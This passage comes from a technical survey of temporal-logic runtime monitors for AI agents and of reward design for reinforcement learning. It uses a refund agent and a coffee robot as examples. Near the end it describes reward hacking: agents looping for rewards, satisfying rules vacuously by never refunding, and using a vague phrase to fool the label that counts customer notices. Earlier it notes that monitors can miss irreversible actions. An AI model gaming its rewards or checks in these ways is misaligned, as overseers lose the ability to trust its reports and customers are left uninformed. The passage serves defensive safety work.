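*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a system that reduces each situation to the propositions in the rule and uses earlier runs to estimate how often one such state leads to another. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. During a run, the system calculates the probability that a CTL property will continue to hold and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

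Suppose that, in past runs, an agent with an unverified customer verified them at the next step 90% of the time, continued talking 8% of the time and paid a premature refund 2% of the time. If v is the probability that it eventually violates R1 from this state, then:

v = 0.02 + 0.08v, so v = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

The probability of remaining safe is about 97.8%. A threshold of 0.95 would let the agent continue, and one of 0.99 would trigger an intervention with every unverified customer. A calm customer and a manipulative one look the same in the chain unless a proposition records the difference. The company would also have to estimate the probabilities again after changing the agent's model.

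### Comparing the methods

| Method | Guarantee | What it needs | Work during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | keeps the safety rule if the environment model is right | a model of the environment | look up the permitted actions |
| TRAC with interventions | none; lowers the estimated risk | the ability to sample the agent's model | several continuations per step |
| Agent-C | every permitted call fits the encoded rules | tool calls and records; token probabilities for efficient use | a solver query per call |
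| ContrAgent | never permits a call it detects as a violation | tool calls and their results | progression of each contract |
| LogicGuard | each action fits the rules currently in force | propositions for states and actions | an automaton check; the critic works between runs |
| ProbGuard | none; estimates the probability of staying safe | recorded runs of a similar agent | a query to the learned chain |

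ContrAgent added about 0.16 milliseconds per call in the AgentDojo replay. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds, although the increase includes time spent on regenerated calls and any extra conversation, as well as on the solver. The two systems' developers used different agents and tasks in their tests, so the results can't be used to compare speed or lost task success directly.

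Agent-C's slower check can prevent some violations that ContrAgent would miss. In the earlier example, where the agent is not allowed to send notices after a handover, Agent-C would reject a handover while a notice is still due, because Z3 checks the rules together. ContrAgent checks each contract separately and would permit the handover.

For R1 and similar rules about tool calls, an exact check before execution is clearly better than a forecast. Forecasts are more useful when the violation comes several steps after the decision that caused it, and when a mistaken intervention does little harm.

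### Agents that get stuck

Blocking an agent's action does not ensure that it will try an acceptable alternative. In SOPBench's healthcare domain, ContrAgent lowered success on permitted tasks from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues found that the agent received the explanation and could try again, but did not.

An agent can also keep proposing the same forbidden call. Agent-C limits the number of attempts and then adds an error message to the conversation. LogicGuard removes a rule that has blocked the agent too often. That makes sense for a rule against making a second pickaxe, which may have been a bad guess by the critic. But removing R1 this way would let an agent get an unauthorised refund by requesting it repeatedly, so a company would have to exempt its safety rules.

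Sometimes the rules leave the agent no useful action. If the mail service is down and the software refuses to close a conversation while a notice is outstanding, the agent can neither finish nor satisfy R2. LogicGuard falls back on a minimal set of handwritten rules when its rules exclude every feasible action. For a refund agent, handing the conversation to a member of staff is the safer fallback, and the company should make sure no other rule blocks the handover.

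### Actions that cannot be undone

When a monitor checks a run can matter more than the logic it uses. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) can halt a run based on temporal conditions, but only before the next call to the model, after the current group of tool calls has finished. In its tests, it also could not stop a run before step 50. This is enough to save tokens, which is how the developers measure its benefit, but it would not stop a refund in the group of calls that triggered the halt.

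ContrAgent checks tool calls before execution, but some of its propositions depend on the tool's result. It can withhold a bad result from the agent, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done. A rule about an irreversible action should therefore depend only on facts available before the call.

Where that is impossible, the company can change the action. If the payment tool first reserves the money and releases it an hour later, a monitor or a staff member has time to cancel a premature refund. The delay also makes honest customers wait, so the company may want to apply it only to large payments or to cases where the verification label is "unknown". Software can also hold back a notice to the customer for checking, but once the customer has read a false statement about their money, the agent can only correct it.

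## Specifying rewards in reinforcement learning

The methods described so far monitor or restrict an agent that someone has already trained. A formula can also be used in training, to determine what the agent gets rewarded for. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. The usual model of its environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of:

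- a set of states, such as the positions of a robot in a building;
- a set of actions;
- for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state, which the agent does not know in advance;
- a reward for each move.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

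### Rewards that depend on the past

Suppose a robot must fetch coffee and then deliver it to an office without touching a plant. If the state is only the robot's position, a reward for entering the office also goes to a robot that arrives without coffee.

Adding a reward for visiting the coffee machine can make the robot's behaviour worse. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95, each visit to the machine gives a reward of 0.1, and entering the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one training run). A robot that reaches the machine after two steps and the office after 20 receives a discounted total of about 0.45. A robot that steps on and off the machine's square forever, visiting it every second step, receives about 0.93.

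The task needs a non-Markovian reward, which depends on earlier steps as well as the current one. In LTL, the task is:

F(coffee and X F office) and G(not plant)

For some tasks, no choice of Markovian rewards works. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step the car stays at home or makes a trip, and its score is its long-run average reward per step. A compliant car makes one trip and then stays at home forever, so its average is the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves has the same average. Rewards for individual moves therefore cannot guarantee that every optimal policy complies, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

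### From a formula to a reward

The solution is to give the agent a memory of the relevant part of the past. Software first compiles the formula into an automaton, as it would for a monitor. For the coffee task, the automaton has four states. If the robot touches a plant, the automaton moves to the Failed state, whatever else happens at that step.

| Automaton state | Moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|
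| Empty-handed (the start) | coffee leads to Carrying; a plant leads to Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | office leads to Delivered; a plant leads to Failed | 1 on the move to Delivered, otherwise 0 |
| Delivered | the episode ends | none |
| Failed | the episode ends | none |

The software then pairs the environment's state with the automaton's state. A robot on a grid of 49 squares now has 49 × 4 = 196 possible states. On a square between the coffee machine and the office, the best move is towards the machine if the robot is empty-handed and towards the office if it is carrying coffee. A policy that depended only on position would have to choose the same move in both cases.

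In the product construction, the reward is Markovian because the automaton's state records everything about the past that the formula requires. This allows the use of an ordinary learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out that this works without knowing the transition probabilities. The software takes a step in the real environment, checks which propositions hold, and updates the automaton.

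The table evaluates the task under LTLf and ends the episode at delivery. On an infinite trace, the formula would never be certain to hold, because the robot could still touch a plant after delivering the coffee. A reward that waited for certainty would never arrive. A designer who wants to keep infinite traces can require the robot to avoid plants only until delivery:

(not plant) U (coffee and not plant and X((not plant) U (office and not plant)))

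### Reward machines

A reward machine generalises this table. Alur and colleagues define it as a finite set of states, a starting state, a function that updates the state after each move of the environment, and a function that sets the reward for each move. The designer can choose any rewards, not just 1 on acceptance.

For instance, the reward machine could give 0.1 when the robot goes from Empty-handed to Carrying. That move can happen only once in an episode, so the robot that keeps returning to the coffee machine now receives about 0.09 in total. The petrol-station task has a reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. It gives 1 per step while the count is one, so a car that visits exactly once averages 1 per step and any other car averages 0.

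Designers can write reward machines by hand or derive them from formulas. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) examines several formal languages for this purpose. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) cites that paper among those showing that temporal formulas support automated reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) notes that this line of work covers only the part of LTL that finite expressions can capture.

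### Tasks that never end

Suppose the robot must eventually return to its dock and stay there forever, written FG dock. No finite run can show whether it has succeeded, so the learner needs a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Only a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express FG dock, but it can allow several next states for the same input, and the product construction requires a single one.

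Limit-deterministic Büchi automata solve this by confining the nondeterministic choices to an initial part of the automaton and letting the agent make them. The automaton for FG dock starts in a waiting state. At any step, the agent may take an extra action that jumps to the accepting state, in effect claiming that it will stay in the dock from then on. If it later leaves the dock, the automaton moves permanently to a failed state. The agent must therefore learn both how to reach the dock and when to jump.

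Hasanbeig and colleagues gave a fixed reward whenever the automaton reached an accepting state. Hahn and colleagues showed that, under this reward, the policy with the highest discounted return is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula. In their own method, each visit to an accepting state ends the run with a small probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises the probability of ending this way. A policy that visits accepting states forever is certain to end this way, while one that makes ten visits and then fails has a 65% chance if λ is 0.9 and about a 1% chance if λ is 0.999. The method finds a policy most likely to satisfy the formula if λ is close enough to 1, but Alur and colleagues note that how close it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

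### LTL2Action

The methods above train an agent for one formula. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a new formula in each episode so that they could also follow formulas not seen in training. The agent receives the formula itself instead of an automaton state, and progression rewrites the formula after every step. Once the agent has collected the coffee, for example, "F(coffee and X F office)" becomes "F office". The reward is 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", and either result ends the episode. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy using only the current state and the rewritten formula can do as well as one using the whole history.

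One of the paper's example instructions is to go to a red square and then a green one without touching a blue one, written F(red and F green) and G(not blue). An agent that carries it out never receives a positive reward under the paper's scheme, because after the agent reaches the green square, the remaining formula is G(not blue), which can become false but never true.

They also showed why the agent should know the whole remaining task and not just its next goal. Their small test environment had two rooms whose doors locked behind the agent. Both rooms contained a blue square, but one also had a green square and the other a red one. The task was either to go to blue and then green, or to go to blue and then red. An agent that knew only that blue came next chose the wrong room half the time.

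The main experiments used a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each on two squares. The agent had to visit letters in a given order while avoiding others. The table shows the average total reward, which ranges from −1 if the agent always breaks the instruction to 1 if it always succeeds. The longer tasks had sequences of up to six letters instead of three, and the broader ones had up to three sequences to complete instead of two.

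| Agent | Tasks as in training | Longer tasks | Broader tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression, formula read as a tree | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Progression, formula read as a string | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| No progression, formula read as a string | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Information about the next goals only | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence for progression because both agents read the formula with the same type of neural network. Progression was not enough by itself on the longer tasks, where the agent that read formulas as strings lost more than half its score. The agent that knew only its next goals matched the progression agents on the broader tasks, despite doing poorly in the locked rooms. Knowing only the next goals hurts most when an early choice can block a later one.

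*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) presents a later method that works with sequences of subgoals. The policy for the current subgoal also takes the later subgoals as input, which addresses the problem of the locked rooms. Training begins with sequences of one subgoal and moves on to longer ones when the agent's success rate passes a threshold. At each level, the software generates several random sequences and trains the agent on the one with the lowest predicted return.

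### Discounting can favour the less reliable policy

A discounted reward measures speed as well as success. The table compares two policies when γ is 0.95 and the agent receives 1 for completing the coffee task.

| Policy | Probability of success | Steps needed | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100% | 100 | 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 |
| Hasty | 50% | 1 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |

The careful policy is twice as likely to satisfy the formula, but a learner that maximises the return will choose the hasty one. A discount factor γ above about 0.993 would make it choose the careful policy instead. If the careful policy took 10,000 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.99993. The designer has to choose γ before knowing how long the best policy takes.

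Alur and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution, even for a formula as simple as F goal. Their proof uses an environment with two actions. The quick action leads straight to the goal or to a dead end. The slow action leads to a waiting state, which the agent can leave only for the goal.

1. Suppose that the quick action never fails and the agent can never leave the waiting state. Any correct reward must then give the quick action a higher return, by some margin.
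2. Now suppose that the quick action fails very rarely, and that at each step the agent has a tiny chance of leaving the waiting state. The slow action reaches the goal eventually with certainty, so it is now the better choice.
3. If that chance is small enough, the slow action's early steps will almost certainly look the same as before, and discounting makes everything after them nearly worthless. The quick action still has the higher return.

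For every reward and discount factor fixed in advance, some transition probabilities make the wrong policy optimal. The proof also covers reward machines and rewards that depend on the whole history.

The theorem assumes that the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, and that the translation must give exactly the right policy whatever they are, without changing the environment. Some methods do change the environment, or use different discount factors in different states. These can preserve the best policy if their parameters are close enough to 1, but the required values, like that of λ, depend on the unknown probabilities.

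### Which formulas an agent can learn with guarantees

Alur and colleagues' result concerns translation into rewards, so it leaves open whether an algorithm could learn from the formula in some other way. Yang and colleagues asked when any algorithm can be guaranteed to be "probably approximately correct", which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trial steps the algorithm needs may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

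They proved that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. For example, "p and X p" is finitary because two steps settle it. F p and G p are not, because no fixed number of steps is always enough to settle them.

The proof for F goal uses two environments that an agent cannot easily tell apart. In both, the agent has two actions and usually stays where it is. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with a small probability p at each attempt, and the second action leads to a trap with the same probability. In the other, the actions are swapped. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess which action is right. Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of trial steps:

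N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a 90% chance of success, this is about 1,600 steps if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of steps is enough for every environment.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety properties. Suppose one route past the plants is safe and another leads to a collision once in a million steps. After 1,000 trial steps on each, the robot will almost certainly have had no collisions. But if it follows the second route forever, a collision is certain. A tiny error in an estimated probability can therefore change the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0.

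Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including the one by Hahn and colleagues. In one test, they used the pair of actions just described and reduced p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of steps needed to find a good policy with 90% probability rose steeply, as the theorem predicts.

#### What the result means for deadlines

R1, R2 and R3 are not finitary, even though R3 has a deadline, because a new refund can always restart that deadline. Limiting the length of the whole run makes a rule finitary. If the company ends every conversation after 50 steps, those 50 steps are enough to decide whether each of the three rules was followed.

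The guarantee would still be of little use for a language-model agent, because the number of trial steps may grow with the number of states. If each different conversation counts as a state, a single ten-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ states.

Despite the theorem, an algorithm can still give a guarantee if it knows something about the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability. It can also report a bound on how good a policy it has found within a fixed budget, although Yang and colleagues note that this bound may be vacuous.

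### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues change the discounting so that it applies only at visits to an accepting state, each of which earns the agent a reward of 1. If the automaton stays in its accepting state after a delivery, the careful policy now has a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and the hasty one a return of 10. Multiplying these returns by 1 − γ gives 1 and 0.5, the two policies' probabilities of success.

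The same change removes another distortion. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, a safe action leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every second step. A risky action leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to failure. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.95 and α = 0.6, the risky action has a return of 12.0 and the safe one 10.3. They claim that the risky action has the higher return for any discount factor once α exceeds ½, but by their formula the threshold is 1/(1 + γ), which approaches ½ only as γ approaches 1. With eventual discounting, the safe action has the higher return for every α below 1.

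A policy can still collect rewards for a while and then fail. If it always makes k visits before failing, its return multiplied by 1 − γ is 1 − γᵏ. With ten visits and γ = 0.95, this is 0.40, so the policy beats one that truly succeeds 30% of the time. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's probability of success falls short of the best possible by at most:

2 log(1/γ) × m

Here m is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. If m is 10, the bound is about 1.03 at γ = 0.95, which is uninformative, and 0.02 at γ = 0.999. m is finite in an environment with finitely many states and actions, but the designer doesn't know its value in advance. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, as Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge.

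Eventual discounting is simpler than earlier methods but not entirely new. Alur and colleagues describe an earlier method with two discount factors, one of which is 1 and applies only to steps without a reward. Eventual discounting also has the drawback of ignoring delays, so a robot that delivers coffee in an hour gets the same return as one that takes a year, unless the formula contains a deadline.

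### Average rewards

Using the long-run average reward per step also avoids discounting, because a finite delay does not affect the average. Alur and colleagues showed that reward machines with average rewards can express "eventually" and "always" without changing which policies are best. They also proved that no machine that reads only the propositions can do this for GF p in every environment. They left open whether a machine could do it if its design also considered the environment's states and actions.

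*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a positive answer for every LTL formula by constructing a machine that issues rewards. Suppose the formula is GF dock and the robot can move between the dock and a corridor forever. The machine selects a minimal set of states and moves that must include the dock, with one action for each state. Only a robot that eventually keeps to such a set forever receives an average reward of 1. The more obvious design, which gives a reward of 1 for every step in this area, fails because a robot that stayed in the corridor would receive the maximum without ever docking.

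The same paper shows that an agent can learn the best policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems. Its policies approach the best one as training continues, but the agent can never know that it has trained for long enough. The theorem of Yang and colleagues rules out any stronger guarantee.

### Rewards that rarely arrive

An agent may learn nothing for a long time even if its reward is correct. If random exploration completes the coffee task in one episode out of 10,000, the agent will usually go through thousands of episodes before its first reward.

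Voloshin and colleagues reduce this problem by reusing experience. The software has the complete automaton, so it can compute what effect each move would have had in any automaton state. When an empty-handed robot walks into the office, the software also stores the move as if the robot had been carrying coffee, with a reward of 1. The robot can then learn the way to the office before it has ever fetched coffee. This works because the robot moves the same way with or without coffee.

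They tested the method in two grid worlds, a continuous two-dimensional world and a simple driving simulator. It sped up learning considerably in all of them except the driving simulator. They judged the final policies mostly by looking at sample runs, because nobody knows how to compute the probability of success in the continuous environments. They compared the method only with the same learner without the extra data, so the results don't show how it ranks against other ways of handling rare rewards.

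#### Paying for partial progress

The designer can also reward progress. The four verdicts used in monitoring do not help with the coffee task, since a robot has "currently violated" the formula both before and after it collects the coffee. The automaton's states do distinguish the two situations. To use them safely, the designer can assign a value Φ to each automaton state and add this to the reward for every move:

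γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let Φ be 0.5 for Carrying and 0 for the other states, with γ = 0.95. The robot then earns an extra reward of 0.475 as soon as it collects the coffee. It loses 0.025 for each further step with the coffee, and loses 0.5 when it delivers the coffee and receives the main reward of 1. The discounted extra rewards total zero for every policy, because each Φ term added at one step is subtracted at the next. The robot gets an early signal, but the ranking of the policies stays the same, so the extra rewards don't correct the preference for hasty policies.

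Other graded rewards change the goal. Winkler and colleagues list *LTL and Beyond* alongside De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) and Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) as work connecting monitoring with attaining rewards. A monitor can output rewards if it is a transducer, an automaton that produces a value with each move. Instead of a verdict, a quantitative monitor outputs a number, such as the share of refunds that have had a notice.

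For R2, a graded reward helps an agent that has learned to send some notices but not all. It can also favour the wrong agent. Suppose that each conversation has ten refunds, and that one agent always sends nine notices while another sends all ten in 80% of conversations and none in the rest. The graded reward is 0.9 for the first agent and 0.8 for the second, but the first never satisfies the formula and the second satisfies it in 80% of conversations. Which agent is better depends on whether the company cares about the number of uninformed customers or about complete compliance, so the company should decide that before it chooses the reward.

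### Training a language-model agent on a formula

The experiments above trained agents in grids and simple simulators. To train the refund agent the same way, a company could run it with simulated customers, label each conversation, and reward the agent if the conversation satisfied R1 and R2 and solved the customer's problem.

The product construction would add little because a language model normally reads the whole conversation so far, so its state already includes whether a verification has taken place. The formula is still useful because software can compute the reward from it without asking a person to rate each conversation. Progression also identifies the step at which R1 became false, so software can penalise the premature refund instead of spreading the penalty over every message.

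Reusing experience is harder here. If the software treated the customer as already verified in a conversation that contains no verification, it would be describing a situation that can never arise. It would have to rewrite the conversation as well, and a verified customer might have answered differently.

Labelling is the main practical obstacle. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume an error-free labelling function, which is reasonable for coloured squares but not for free text. Training on 100,000 conversations of 50 steps each would require labels for five million steps, too many for people to check. Rewards based only on tool calls would be more practical.

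A trained agent would still need a monitor. Alamdari and colleagues point out that training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback do not guarantee safety in deployment. Using a formula as a reward does not guarantee it either, because the reward makes compliant behaviour more likely but does not rule out violations.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, as the robot did by repeatedly returning to the coffee machine. A formula prevents that particular trick because repeating one part of the task does not complete the task. The formula also makes the intended behaviour explicit enough to test on example traces before training. Alur and colleagues add that software can independently check the trained policy against the formula, which is harder with a list of numerical rewards.

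If a formula omits part of the goal, an agent can satisfy it without achieving the goal. An agent rewarded only for satisfying R1 and R2 can earn the maximum reward by never paying a refund, which satisfies both rules vacuously. Adding "F resolved" to the reward helps only if *resolved* means that the customer got what they were entitled to. Vacuous satisfaction is a more serious problem in training than in an audit, because training searches for the easiest way to satisfy the formula.

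Training can also reinforce behaviour that exploits labelling errors, such as the earlier example of counting "You'll hear from us soon" as a notice. Suppose that sending a real notice fails 5% of the time. An agent that sends real notices satisfies R2 in 95% of conversations with a refund, whereas one that uses the phrase appears to satisfy it in all of them. Training will favour the phrase, so the agent can come to use it routinely even if the labelling error was rare before training.

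An agent that is penalized for breaking a rule may still break it if doing so gives a higher expected return. Suppose that a short route past the plants takes five steps and succeeds 90% of the time, touching a plant otherwise, while a safe route takes 15 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 for delivery and a penalty of 1 for touching a plant, the short route has an expected return of 0.62 and the safe route 0.46. The penalty would have to exceed about 3 to make the safe route better, and this threshold is different for every building. If touching a plant is unacceptable, a shield that blocks the dangerous moves is better than a larger penalty.

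The company should also keep some evidence out of the reward. If a language model's labels determine the reward for R2, the company can check them against the email server's record of sent notices. If the labels show more notices after training but the server's record does not, the agent has probably learned to get favourable labels instead of informing the customer.
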